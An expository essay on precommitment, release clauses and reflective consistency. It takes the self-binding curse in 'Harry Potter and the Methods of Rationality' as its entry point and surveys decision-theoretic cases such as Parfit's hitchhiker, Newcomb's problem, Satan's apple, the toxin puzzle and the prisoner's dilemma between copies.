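# Binding oneself against one's own copies: precommitment, release clauses and reflective consistency

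## The puzzle: why add an exception to a rule that already forbids attack?

Precommitment means acting now to remove or penalise some of one's own later options. A shopper who leaves the credit card at home precommits to spending less, and a company that signs a contract with a penalty for late delivery precommits to delivering on time. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists study precommitment because an agent with fewer options sometimes ends up better off. This can happen because other people adjust their conduct to what the agent can still do, or because the agent distrusts its own later choices and rules some of them out.

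In a special case, the other party is a copy, meaning an agent that starts with the same decision procedure, memories and goals as another and may later diverge from it. An agent that expects to face copies of itself might bind all of them, itself included, to a rule such as "no copy may attack another". The rule is unconditional if it holds whatever the other parties do. The agent could also add a release clause, such as "unless the other attacks first", which sets when the rule stops holding. The event that releases the parties, here a first attack, is the clause's trigger.

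The release clause is there in case the rule against attack fails. If the rule always worked, no copy would attack first and the clause would never apply. Under an unconditional rule, a copy that finds a way around the ban can attack others that still have to obey it, so every copy has a reason to look for one.

### The curse

The puzzle comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which retells the Harry Potter story in a world where Harry's aunt married a scientist and Harry arrives at the school of magic with a scientific outlook. Yudkowsky is an AI researcher and decision theorist, and he built a problem from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, into the novel's closing chapters.

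Tom Riddle, the dark wizard known as Voldemort, has made himself nearly immortal. If someone destroys his body, his mind survives elsewhere and can return in a new one. He wants an opponent as capable as he is to keep eternity interesting, so he imprints his mind on the infant Harry. "We would play the game against each other forever", he explains. But such an opponent would also be as ruthless as he is. So he places a curse on himself and every copy of himself that forbids any of them to end another's life, which means destroying its immortality and not just its current body. The curse lifts when one copy tries to do this to another.

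Years later Harry shoots at him. Voldemort, who had set a trap to make Harry do it, announces the result: "Now cursse iss lifted, and I may kill you any time I wissh." (The doubled letters mark Parseltongue, a snake language in which, according to the novel, nobody can lie.)

An attempt on a copy's life triggers the curse's release clause, even if the attempt fails. If the clause required a successful killing, it would release the victim only after they were dead. The clause frees the copy under attack, though it is easily misread as a licence for the attacker, who by then has already got around the ban.

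### The exchange of February 2015

Readers on LessWrong, an online forum where Yudkowsky's work has a large following, argued about the curse in Gondolinian's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, February 2015* (2015), which opened on 25 February for comments on chapter 112. One reader, Astazha, did not believe that the curse had a release clause, arguing that nobody would write one because "the 2nd part is useless if the first part works". Astazha concluded that Voldemort was still under the curse, still could not kill Harry, and was lying about it in a language that supposedly made lying impossible.

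Set out in steps, the argument against the clause runs as follows:

1. The purpose of the rule is to stop any copy from killing another.
2. The rule works, so no copy can make the attempt. **(Disputed: enforcement cannot fail.)**
3. The release clause takes effect only after some copy has made the attempt.
4. Therefore the release clause never takes effect.
5. A clause that never takes effect serves no purpose.
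6. Therefore a competent author of the rule leaves the clause out.

Astazha also thought that an exception could do harm. In the novel's tale of the witch Baba Yaga, a magical truce fails to protect her, and Astazha took this to mean that a careful wizard leaves no opening. On this view the release clause has no benefit and some risk, because a clever copy may use it in a way its author did not intend.

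A reader with the username lfghjkl replied in four sentences. Without the clause, any copy that exploited "a bug in magic" to cancel the ban "would have a huge advantage over all the others". The reply leaves a couple of steps for the reader to fill in. With those supplied, it runs:

1. The curse may contain a loophole, meaning any way to do what a binding was meant to prevent, whether through its wording or through a failure of enforcement. **(Disputed: enforcement can fail.)**
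2. Voldemort is clever enough to know this, and to know that at least one copy will eventually find the loophole.
3. If the rule is unconditional, the copy that finds the loophole can attack while the rule still stops every other copy from answering.
4. Each copy can work this out, so each has to find the loophole before the others do.
5. The search wastes their time and defeats the purpose of the curse.
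6. Therefore the curse needs a clause that frees the victim of an attack.

The two readers disagree about whether enforcement can fail, and the rest of each reader's argument follows from their answer. Neither suggests that a release clause would be useful under a rule that could never fail, and lfghjkl's case for one begins with the bug.

Part of the trouble is that a rule can "work" in the sense that nobody has broken it so far, or in the sense that nobody could ever break it. Astazha's argument depends on the second sense, but the copies living under the curse can only observe the first. This makes lfghjkl's position easier to defend than it first appears. The novel's magic is whimsical, which is why lfghjkl thought a bug "highly likely", but the argument holds even if a bug is unlikely or doesn't exist, as long as the copies cannot rule one out and each knows the others cannot either.

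lfghjkl's reply overreaches in one place by calling the search Voldemort's "only correct move", which the premises don't establish. A copy that expects a long search with a tiny chance of success may do better not to search, depending on how the odds weigh against the downsides.

Astazha later conceded having overstated the point about lying, but still held that the threat to kill Harry was a bluff. The concession did not affect the argument about the clause. The plot gives each reader some support. Harry was a copy and was able to shoot, so the ban had failed to bind at least one of the parties it was meant to cover. But Voldemort got free by luring Harry into pulling the trigger, which is the kind of misuse that someone who distrusts exceptions would worry about. A novelist can arrange events to suit either side, so these facts show little more than that the two concerns are compatible.

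### The game the copies face

Astazha described the curse as Voldemort's way around the prisoner's dilemma, and explained in the full discussion thread that Voldemort would need one because he "would defect in a heartbeat" and knows it. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Here, two copies, A and B, each decide whether to keep the peace or attack, without knowing what the other has decided. The numbers show how much each copy values the outcome, with A's number first.

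| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the peace, A gets 5 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If B attacks, A gets 1 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B because the table is symmetrical. So both attack and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had kept the peace.

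The outcome in which both attack is a Nash equilibrium, a concept that takes its name from the mathematician John Nash. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Mutual attack passes this test, since a copy that switched to peace on its own would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual peace fails it, since a copy that switched to attack on its own would rise from 3 to 5. (This is the standard analysis, which treats each copy's choice as independent of the other's. Whether that is the right way for copies to reason is a separate and contested question.)

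Precommitment removes options from the game. If a curse makes attack impossible for both copies, only the top left cell of the table remains and each gets 3, so both have a reason to welcome the curse before play begins. But it has to cover both. If A alone gives up the ability to attack, B attacks and A gets 0, which is worse for A than having no curse. Voldemort's curse avoids this problem in theory, because it covers its author and all his copies.

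In the table, if A finds a way around the curse and B does not, A can choose either row while B is still limited to the left-hand column. A therefore attacks and gets 5, while B gets 0. This is worse for B than the open conflict that the curse was supposed to prevent.

A precommitment can also leave an option open but attach a penalty to it. One reader in the thread guessed that there might be a further curse that would kill every Riddle if one Riddle killed another. A copy that had found a way around the ban on killing would then still have a reason to hold back. The drawback is that a single madman or accident would kill every copy.

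### Threats, promises and clauses that never take effect

Two more ideas are needed to judge Astazha's fifth premise, that a clause which never takes effect serves no purpose.

A promise is a declaration that one will do something the other party wants, and a threat is a declaration that one will do something they do not want. Either can be conditional. Before the shooting, Voldemort tells Harry that he does not intend to raise his hand or magic against him, "sso long ass you do not raisse your hand or magic againsst me". This is a conditional promise that also contains a threat, and it has the same structure as a rule with a release clause. But a declaration of intent leaves the speaker free to go back on it if doing so later becomes advantageous, whereas the curse removes that option.

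Game theorists use subgame perfection to separate declarations a rational agent would carry out from those it would not. A subgame is the part of a game that begins at some point in play and includes everything that could follow. A set of strategies is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches.

For example, suppose A moves first and B sees what A has done before responding. If A keeps the peace, both get 3. If A attacks, B can give way, which leaves A with 5 and B with 0, or strike back. In this version of the game, striking back leaves both worse off than giving way would, with 1 for A and −1 for B. B threatens to strike back anyway, and A keeps the peace. This is a Nash equilibrium. A would fall from 3 to 1 by attacking, and B wouldn't gain by dropping the threat, since B gets 3 either way while A keeps the peace. But the equilibrium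 is not subgame perfect. Once A has attacked, B does better to give way, because 0 is more than −1. A can foresee this and therefore attacks.

Now suppose B can destroy its own ability to give way, and does so where A can see it. B's threat to strike back becomes credible, so A keeps the peace and B never has to carry it out. B gets 3 instead of 0 because of its precommitment, even though the precommitment never takes effect in the sense of Astazha's fifth premise.

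So the fifth premise is false as a general claim. Provisions for events that never happen can still change what people do, and deterrence depends on this. The fifth premise holds only if the second is true in its strongest form, because if no copy can attack, there is nothing to deter. If enforcement might fail, Astazha can rely on neither premise.

A release clause, though, restores the victim's option to respond to an attack without committing it to retaliate. B's precommitment in the example, by contrast, removes an option. With the numbers in the original table, the victim would respond, since 1 is more than 0. With the ruinous numbers it would not, and an attacker who knew this would have little to fear from the clause.

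### What the story simplifies

The novel simplifies two things, the first of which is enforcement. The curse needs no police, courts or inspectors, and it directly limits what anyone it takes hold of can do. A treaty depends on governments to watch one another and respond to breaches, and a software restriction depends on code that someone may be able to change. This favours Astazha, because a release clause is needed less as enforcement gets closer to perfect.

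The second simplification is the trigger. In the story, one copy fires a gun at another, and the curse lifts at once. Nobody has to establish who started it, or whether the shot was an accident or a warning. Real attacks can be hard to attribute, and each side in a conflict may sincerely believe that the other struck first. The clause looks much safer in the story because its trigger cannot be set off by mistake.

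Neither reader's reasoning depends on magic, because the problem arises for any group of agents with similar abilities that share a ban on attack and cannot be certain it will hold. The problem is harder for copies because they all began with the same talents, so a copy that finds a flaw in the rule can expect the others to find it too. Among rivals of unequal skill, the strongest might feel secure because the weaker ones might never find the flaw.

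## Why a rational agent would bind itself, and what reflective consistency requires

An agent may precommit because it distrusts its own later choices or because it wants to change what other people do. These two reasons come from separate lines of work in economics.

### Changing preferences and changing other people's conduct

An agent may expect its preferences to change. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. He knows he will want to go to the Sirens once he hears them, and he prefers to prevent this beforehand.

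The economist Robert Strotz turned this into a general problem in 1956. He asked when a person who plans their spending over time will still want to follow the plan later, if nothing unexpected happens. They will if each extra week of delay cuts a reward's value by the same proportion, but under other patterns they generally won't. Suppose someone values A dollars, t weeks away, at A/(1 + t). Today, $100 in ten weeks is worth 100/11, or about 9.1, and $150 in eleven weeks is worth 150/12, or 12.5, so this person plans to wait for the $150. Ten weeks later, the $100 is available at once and is worth 100, while the $150 is still a week away and is worth 75, so the person takes the $100. Economists call this way of valuing delayed rewards hyperbolic discounting, and *Updateless Decision Theory*, an explainer on the LessWrong forum, gives people who keep pressing the snooze button as an everyday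 example. Strotz thought such a person could either precommit or settle for the best plan they trust themselves to follow.

An agent may also bind itself in order to change what other people do. Thomas Schelling, another economist, developed this idea in an essay on bargaining in 1956 and in *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960. In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to persuade the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so proves nothing, but he could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who learns of the bet and has no better offer does best to sell for $16,000.

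The buyer's tastes never change, and he would gladly have paid $17,000 without the bet. The bet works by influencing the seller, so it is useless if the seller never hears of it, whereas Ulysses' ropes would hold him even if nobody else knew about them. Timing matters for the buyer too, because if the seller had already made a similar bet never to accept less than $18,000, they could not make a deal.

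Voldemort's curse is mainly the same kind of case as the buyer's bet. He expects to keep wanting what he wants now, and he knows those wants would lead him and his copies to attack one another. (Copies can diverge over time, so he also has some of Ulysses's reason.) His case is harder than Ulysses's because we can dismiss Ulysses's later desires as the effect of a magic song, but a copy that wants to break the peace has the same goals that Voldemort made the peace to serve.

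### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised the standard example of an agent that needs to bind itself even though its goals stay the same. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) adds numbers to it. An agent is dying in the desert, and death would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. A driver offers a lift into town if the agent will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and pay the driver. The driver can't enforce the deal once they reach town, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether someone is lying.

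An agent that decides afresh in town will keep the money, because by then it is safe, the driver can't take the rescue back, and paying would only make it $1,000 poorer. If the agent foresees this while still in the desert, it can't honestly promise to pay. If it promises anyway, the driver detects the lie and leaves.

Suppose that the driver is equally accurate with honest and dishonest passengers. The expected results are then as follows.

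| | Driver reads the agent correctly (99%) | Driver misreads the agent (1%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent that will pay** | Rescued, loses $1,000 | Left to die, loses $1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| **Agent that will not pay** | Left to die, loses $1,000,000 | Rescued, loses nothing | −$990,000 |

The agent that will pay is $979,010 better off on average. With these stakes, paying is still better on average if the driver is right only slightly more than half the time. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares this kind of prediction to judging people by their reputation, which real drivers and lenders do.

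A precommitment solves the agent's problem. If the agent could sign an enforceable contract in the desert with a $2,000 penalty for not paying, it would prefer to pay in town. The driver would know this, and both would be happy with the arrangement. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent with no contract to sign is rational but unlucky or is making a mistake.

### Three decision theories

The disagreement goes back to three accounts of how an agent should choose. In all of them the agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable they are:

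EU(a) = Σ P(a → o) × U(o)

Here U(o) is the value the agent puts on outcome o, and P(a → o) is the probability of that outcome on the supposition that the agent does a. The theories differ over what that supposition involves.

- In **evidential decision theory**, the agent treats the act as a piece of news. P(a → o) is the ordinary probability of the outcome given that the agent does a, and the best act is the one that would be the best news about the outcome.
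- In **causal decision theory**, the agent supposes that it does a and that everything the act doesn't cause stays as it is. The best act is the one with the best effects in expectation.
- In **functional decision theory**, the agent supposes that its decision procedure gives the answer a wherever anyone runs it. This changes the agent's own act and anything else that depends on the answer, such as an accurate prediction by someone who has studied the agent.

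Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows how evidential, causal and functional decision theory differ. An agent can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise it is empty. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box, because the expected payoff is $990,000 given that choice and $11,000 given the choice to take both. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and taking both adds $1,000 in either case. A functional decision theorist takes only the closed box, because the prediction depends on the same procedure that the agent is now running.

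Functional decision theory resembles evidential decision theory, but the two recommend different choices when nobody is predicting anything. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion in some people's arteries causes both cancer and a love of smoking. On the simplest version of evidential decision theory, an agent who enjoys smoking should give it up, because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion. Causal and functional decision theorists both smoke, because the lesion doesn't depend on what they decide.

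Yudkowsky and Soares use precommitment to contrast Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion problem. A causal decision theorist would gladly accept a binding to take one box if it took effect before the prediction, but would turn down a binding not to smoke, because it would do nothing for their health. A binding is worth having only when someone else is predicting what the agent will do.

The hitchhiker problem divides the theories in yet another way. Once in town, a causal decision theorist sees no benefit in paying. An evidential decision theorist doesn't pay either, because they already know they are safe, and paying would only be bad news that they are $1,000 poorer. A functional decision theorist pays, because the driver's prediction in the desert was based on the same decision procedure that the agent uses in town.

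### Satan's apple

A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still deny that the hitchhiker who won't pay is irrational. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives the best-known defence of this position, using a case in which a perfectly rational agent reaches a disastrous outcome through a series of small steps.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one after another, faster and faster, so that he gets through all of them in a finite time. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden of Eden. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, supplies numbers. The first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2 to Eve, the second is a quarter and worth 1/4, and so on, while expulsion costs her 10. Eve knows all this, and she also knows that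 her choice about one piece has no influence on her choices about the others. She reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I am going to take only finitely many of the other pieces. Then taking the first piece still leaves the total finite, so I stay in the Garden and gain 1/2.
2. Suppose I am going to take infinitely many of the other pieces. Then I lose the Garden whatever I do about the first piece, and taking it still gains me 1/2.
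3. Either way I am better off with the first piece, so I take it.
4. The same reasoning applies to the second piece, the third, and every piece after that.

Eve takes the whole apple, which is worth 1, and loses 10, so she ends up with −9. She would have got 0 by refusing every piece and almost 1 by stopping after the first hundred. Resolving to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because she will still be better off with the next one when Satan offers it, so she will take it for the same reason as before.

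Eve would be safe if she could bind herself at the start to take the first hundred pieces and no others. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that agents like her are "punished, not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". To illustrate, they replace Eve with an endless row of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what anyone else recommends and can only add or withhold a little apple. If the advisers are similar, adviser 37 might take a refusal as evidence that the others will refuse too. An evidential decision theorist would count that as a reason to refuse, but Arntzenius and colleagues, as causal decision theorists, don't.

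They also credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with a qualification. Suppose Eve binds herself to refuse, but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece anyway. Over infinitely many pieces she is certain to slip infinitely often, and she loses the Garden. So a binding that has to hold for ever must be extremely robust. Voldemort wants his curse to last for eternity, but if it has a small, steady chance of failing each century, he should expect it to fail eventually.

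The lack of a binding can cause trouble in finite cases too. *Binding and Its Consequences* includes one that goes back to the philosopher Reed Richter. Death has predicted which of two cities a man will be in tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. The man is halfway between the cities, an hour from each. He is tired and thirsty, and in five hours it will be dark and jackals will come for anyone still in the desert. Whenever he walks towards one city, he grows more confident that Death is there, so under causal decision theory he turns back towards the other. He can foresee that he will waste four hours this way, which he would spend in a tavern if he could bind himself to either city.

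### Is the missing binding an excuse?

The general form of this defence, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle, is that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham thinks we should reject this principle. An Eve who can bind herself has more options, so she faces a different decision problem from an Eve who can't. The fact that Eve would have been fine with the power to bind herself doesn't improve the advice she received without it.

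He concedes that a weaker principle is plausible. If *no* decision theory could keep Eve in the Garden without a binding, it would be unfair to blame any particular one for failing to. But some theories can. Meacham constructs one that he calls cohesive decision theory, in which an agent ranks complete strategies, meaning rules that assign an act to every situation it might face. It ranks them by the beliefs and values that it started with, and then performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to its present situation. In effect the agent does what it would have bound itself to do, whether or not it ever had the chance. (There is no single best strategy for Eve, since each extra piece improves on the last, so Meacham allows her any strategy that is close enough to the limit.)

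Cohesive decision theory has odd results of its own, as Meacham points out. Suppose an alcoholic likes the atmosphere of a bar but will probably give in and drink if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so according to the theory she should go. But a strategy that exists only in her head, unlike the rope that holds Ulysses, won't restrain her if her will fails. The example is a warning about any view on which agents should act as they would ideally have committed themselves to act.

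Meacham's argument seems right to me about the excuse, because judging a theory includes judging the advice it gives to the agents who actually need it.

The power to bind oneself isn't always worth having. Philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes a predictor who puts $100 in a closed box if she foresees that you will take only that box. An open box beside it is empty. You can take the closed box, take both, or let a coin decide. The predictor can foresee your choice but not how the coin lands. You must then bet on whether she foresaw how many boxes you took. If you bet that she did, you win $25 or lose $75. If you bet that she didn't, you win $75 or lose $25.

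If you make the two choices separately, you can take the closed box, bet on the predictor, and collect $125. If you must choose a whole plan in advance, causal decision theory rules that plan out. Once you expect to follow it, you expect the $100 to be in the box, and taking both boxes while betting against the predictor would then pay $175. The only plan you would have no reason to abandon once you expected to follow it is to toss the coin and bet against the predictor, which pays $75 on average. The example assumes a version of causal decision theory in which agents pick the best of their stable options, and Schwarz grants that such situations are unusual.

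### Resolute choice and the toxin puzzle

Other philosophers try to explain how an agent could keep to a plan without ropes or contracts. Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), contrasts sophisticated choosers with resolute ones. A sophisticated chooser predicts what they will want later and rules out any plan they would abandon. In the desert, they foresee that they won't pay and look for a contract to sign. A resolute chooser adopts the plan to pay and then pays because that was the plan.

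David Gauthier reached a similar view by thinking about cooperation. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he defends constrained maximisation, a disposition to cooperate with people who seem to share it, even when one would gain by cheating them. It depends on people being able to judge one another's dispositions reasonably well, as the driver does. The constraint resembles a rule with a release clause more than an unconditional rule, because a constrained maximiser owes nothing to someone who is out to exploit them.

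Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle suggests the opposite. A billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. If you pass, the money will be in your account before you are due to drink, and you keep it even if you never do. The rules forbid side bets, hypnosis and other outside devices.

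You know at midnight that by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and that drinking the toxin can then only make you ill. Kavka concluded that you would struggle to form the intention to drink it, because people can't intend to do what they see they will have no reason to do. A resolute chooser disagrees, forms the plan, collects the money and drinks.

The toxin case closely resembles the hitchhiker's in structure. In both, someone rewards a state of mind, and the act itself only makes the agent worse off. Yet many people who would pay the driver would pour the toxin away, probably because refusing to pay cheats a person who saved your life, whereas pouring away the toxin harms nobody. Yudkowsky and Soares notice a similar split over a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which they regard as equivalent to the hitchhiker's. They take this as a sign that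 intuitions about these cases are too sensitive to framing to settle much. This weakens appeals to intuition on both sides, including any argument for resolute choice that rests on how reasonable it feels to pay the driver.

### Reflective consistency

Reflective consistency is a more theoretical test. A decision procedure passes if an agent using it would not choose to replace it, given the chance. Yudkowsky uses this idea throughout his work on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) claims that causal and evidential decision theorists would choose to imitate a timeless one on a large class of problems. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he says his approach gives reflectively consistent answers to 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen, though this is his own count.

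Reflective consistency differs from dynamic consistency, which concerns plans. On the most common definition, an agent is dynamically consistent if it could rationally continue any plan that it could rationally choose at the start, once it has carried out the earlier parts. The person who planned to wait for $150 and then took $100 fails this test. Such a person would also like to lose the habit, so the two failures often occur together. But if someone offers a large prize to any agent that changes its decision procedure, an agent that has never wavered over a plan might still make the change to get the prize.

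This example also shows that no procedure can be reflectively consistent in every possible world. Meacham discusses a similar property, which he calls being self-recommending. He restricts it to agents who expect to learn from evidence in the normal way, keep their present values, and stick to their procedure. Without these restrictions, an agent that expected to forget something important would count against any theory it followed.

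Causal decision theory fails the test even with restrictions like these. Suppose a causal decision theorist is planning a trip and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending up stranded like the hitchhiker. Rewriting itself today into an agent that pays would cause any driver it meets later to predict its behaviour differently. Being that kind of agent is worth $979,010 to a stranded traveller, so the rewrite is worth about $979 in advance. Causal decision theory itself therefore recommends the rewrite at any price below that.

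But the rewritten agent doesn't become a functional decision theorist, because the rewrite can influence only scans made after it. If a predictor scanned the agent last week and filled the boxes accordingly, nothing the agent does today can change that scan, so it has no causal reason to adopt a rule of taking one box in that case. The date of the rewrite therefore permanently affects how the agent behaves, including towards older copies of itself.

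Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a functional decision theorist doesn't need to rewrite itself, because it already acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to act. Visible precommitments can still be useful, since a driver who can't read a passenger's intentions will want to see a contract however trustworthy the passenger is.

### Does wanting to change a procedure show that it is irrational?

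The argument from reflective consistency against causal decision theory is short:

1. A causal decision theorist who foresaw the hitchhiker problem would choose to stop being one.
2. If a decision theory favours its own replacement in ordinary cases, it is not the correct theory of rational choice. **(Disputed: a rational agent can have good reason to become irrational.)**
3. Therefore causal decision theory is not the correct theory of rational choice.

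In *Understanding Trust*, Abram Demski expresses the idea behind the second premise when he calls a decision theory that recommends switching to another "in some sense inconsistent". Some causal decision theorists accept the first premise but deny the second. Yudkowsky and Soares name Simon Burgess and James Joyce as philosophers who consider this kind of inconsistency over time rational.

Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that which agent an engineer should build is a separate question from which choice is rational for an agent in a given situation. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret, and you will never face a similar situation again. A functional decision theorist refuses, because people who predictably refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since the blackmailer is already here and avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.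 An engineer might still want to build agents that refuse. But an engineer would also avoid building functional decision theorists in a world where someone punished agents for following that theory, and nobody thinks this would prove the theory wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a world is unfair. They want to judge theories by problems in which the outcome depends on what the agent does, not on how it decides, and they say they know of no fair problem in which functional decision theory loses. But they admit that they have no precise definition of fairness. They also have no worked-out account of how to reason about a fixed procedure giving a different answer from the one it actually gives, which is like supposing that a correct sum comes out differently.

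Schwarz adds that an engineer can also get the same benefits by changing what the agent cares about, without giving it a new theory of choice. A causal decision theorist with a strong desire for revenge will refuse to pay blackmailers, because it would rather ruin them than keep its secret.

The second premise is therefore too strong. If an agent would replace its procedure, that is evidence that the procedure serves it badly in the situations it expects to face. This evidence matters a great deal to anyone designing an agent or a binding, but it doesn't settle what "rational" should mean. Designers can write a rule against attack without settling that question.

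### Which standpoint should judge a binding?

An agent can endorse a binding when making it and regret it when the time comes to comply. The hitchhiker stranded in the desert would prefer to be someone who pays the $1,000, but once in town would prefer to keep it. Greene observes in *Rationality and Success* (2013) that standard decision theory privileges the agent's standpoint at the time of decision. Resolute choosers and functional decision theorists give more weight to the earlier standpoint, when the agent could still influence how others would treat it.

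A copy bound by a ban on attack may regret the ban when it sees a chance to attack, just as the hitchhiker regrets the promise. But the ban would protect nobody if it lapsed whenever a copy wanted to attack. The hitchhiker's promise would fail in the same way if it contained the exception "unless I am safely in town", because the driver would notice the exception and drive on.

The regret of a copy under attack is different. In the original table, peace is worth 3 to each copy, open conflict is worth 1, and a copy that is attacked without answering gets 0. If q is the chance that another copy gets around the ban and attacks, an unconditional rule is worth 3(1 − q) on average to a copy that keeps it. For example, the rule is worth 2.7 if q is one in ten. The rule is better than open conflict if q is below two thirds, so a copy can sensibly accept it while knowing that it may come to regret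 it.

A release clause would let a victim that can still answer get 1 instead of 0. The rule would then be worth 3(1 − q) + q, or 2.8 at the same value of q. The clause helps whenever q is above zero, provided that it doesn't make attacks more likely. It also preserves what the binding was meant to achieve. The hitchhiker's rescue depends on the driver's confidence that the payment will come, but peace among the copies doesn't depend on the helplessness of victims, which benefits only the attacker.

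Here the earlier and later standpoints agree, because the copy that accepts the rule and the copy that later suffers an attack would both rather be free to respond to it. A causal decision theorist and a functional decision theorist can both endorse the clause even if they still disagree about the hitchhiker. Meacham allows for this kind of binding when he notes that an agent might commit to certain choices in certain situations and leave its other choices open.

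The agreement breaks down if fighting back leaves the victim worse off than giving way. With the ruinous payoffs used earlier, a victim that fights back gets −1 instead of 0, so a causal decision theorist would give way even with the clause in force. Before the attack, the same agent might have wanted to commit itself to retaliating, in the hope of deterring it. Gauthier's later paper "Assure and Threaten" (1994) treats assurances and threats differently. He asks whether carrying out a plan still leaves the agent better off than if it had never adopted the plan. The hitchhiker who pays passes this test, because without the plan they would be dead in the desert. A victim that carries out a ruinous threat after the threat has failed to deter an attack does not pass.

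## When a copy is a partner and when it is a rival

If the two copies choose independently, then with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. But copies start out with the same decision procedure, so a copy that decides to attack has reason to expect the other to do the same. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether that expectation should affect the choice.

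### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In his version, two prisoners sit apart and each may take $1,000 or leave it. If one leaves it, the other receives $1,000,000. Each gets $1,000,000 if both leave the money and $1,000 if both take it. If only one takes it, that prisoner gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

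Each prisoner gets the million only if the other declines the thousand, and can do nothing about what the other decides. Newcomb's problem is the same, except that the million depends on a prediction. Lewis thought this difference was a detail. The prediction could come before, during or after the choice. Nobody even has to make one, as long as the million depends on some process that could have served to predict the agent. One such process is to build a replica of the agent, put it in the same situation and see what it does. A fellow prisoner is a replica of this kind, though usually a rough one. (Some philosophers object that Lewis overlooks differences in what people in the two situations know, a dispute that Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, takes up. The arithmetic below doesn't depend on who is right.)

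How good does the replica have to be? Let p be the chance, in the agent's own estimate, that both copies choose alike, and suppose this chance is the same whichever way the agent chooses. With the payoffs used so far, an evidential decision theorist compares:

- **Keeping the peace:** 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p
- **Attacking:** 1p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

These are equal when p is 5/7, or about 71%, and above that the evidential decision theorist chooses peace. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If T is the payoff for attacking a peaceful copy, R for mutual peace, P for mutual attack and S for being attacked without attacking back, the threshold is (T − S)/((T − S) + (R − P)). With Lewis's payoffs it is 1,001,000/2,000,000, or 0.5005, so the replica only has to make the same choice slightly more than half the time.

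A causal decision theorist holds the other copy's choice fixed. If a is the chance that the other copy attacks, keeping the peace is worth 3(1 − a) and attacking is worth 5(1 − a) + a. Attacking is better by 2 − a, which is at least 1. Since p doesn't appear here, the causal decision theorist attacks however alike the copies are. Lewis agreed, and said he would take the thousand even if he were certain that his partner would decide as he did.

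### Superrationality

In *Metamagical Themas*, the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter (1985) hoped that intelligent people would cooperate without any binding. In 1983 he tested this by asking twenty friends to make a single choice, to cooperate or defect, which would apply against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each from their pairing, and two defectors $1 each. If only one defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would therefore get $57 in total if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

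Hofstadter argues that reasoning alone should settle the answer, so everyone who reasons correctly must reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. Either everyone cooperates and gets $57, or everyone defects and gets $19, so cooperating is better. Hofstadter calls people superrational if they reason this way and can count on one another to do so. He thinks they should cooperate even if the other players' answers are already on the table in sealed envelopes, since the reasoning that now leads one player to an answer has already led the others to it.

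Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate, but concluded that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does", which is the causal decision theorist's argument. Some of the cooperators had reasons Hofstadter hadn't hoped for, including one who didn't want a magazine to name him as a defector.

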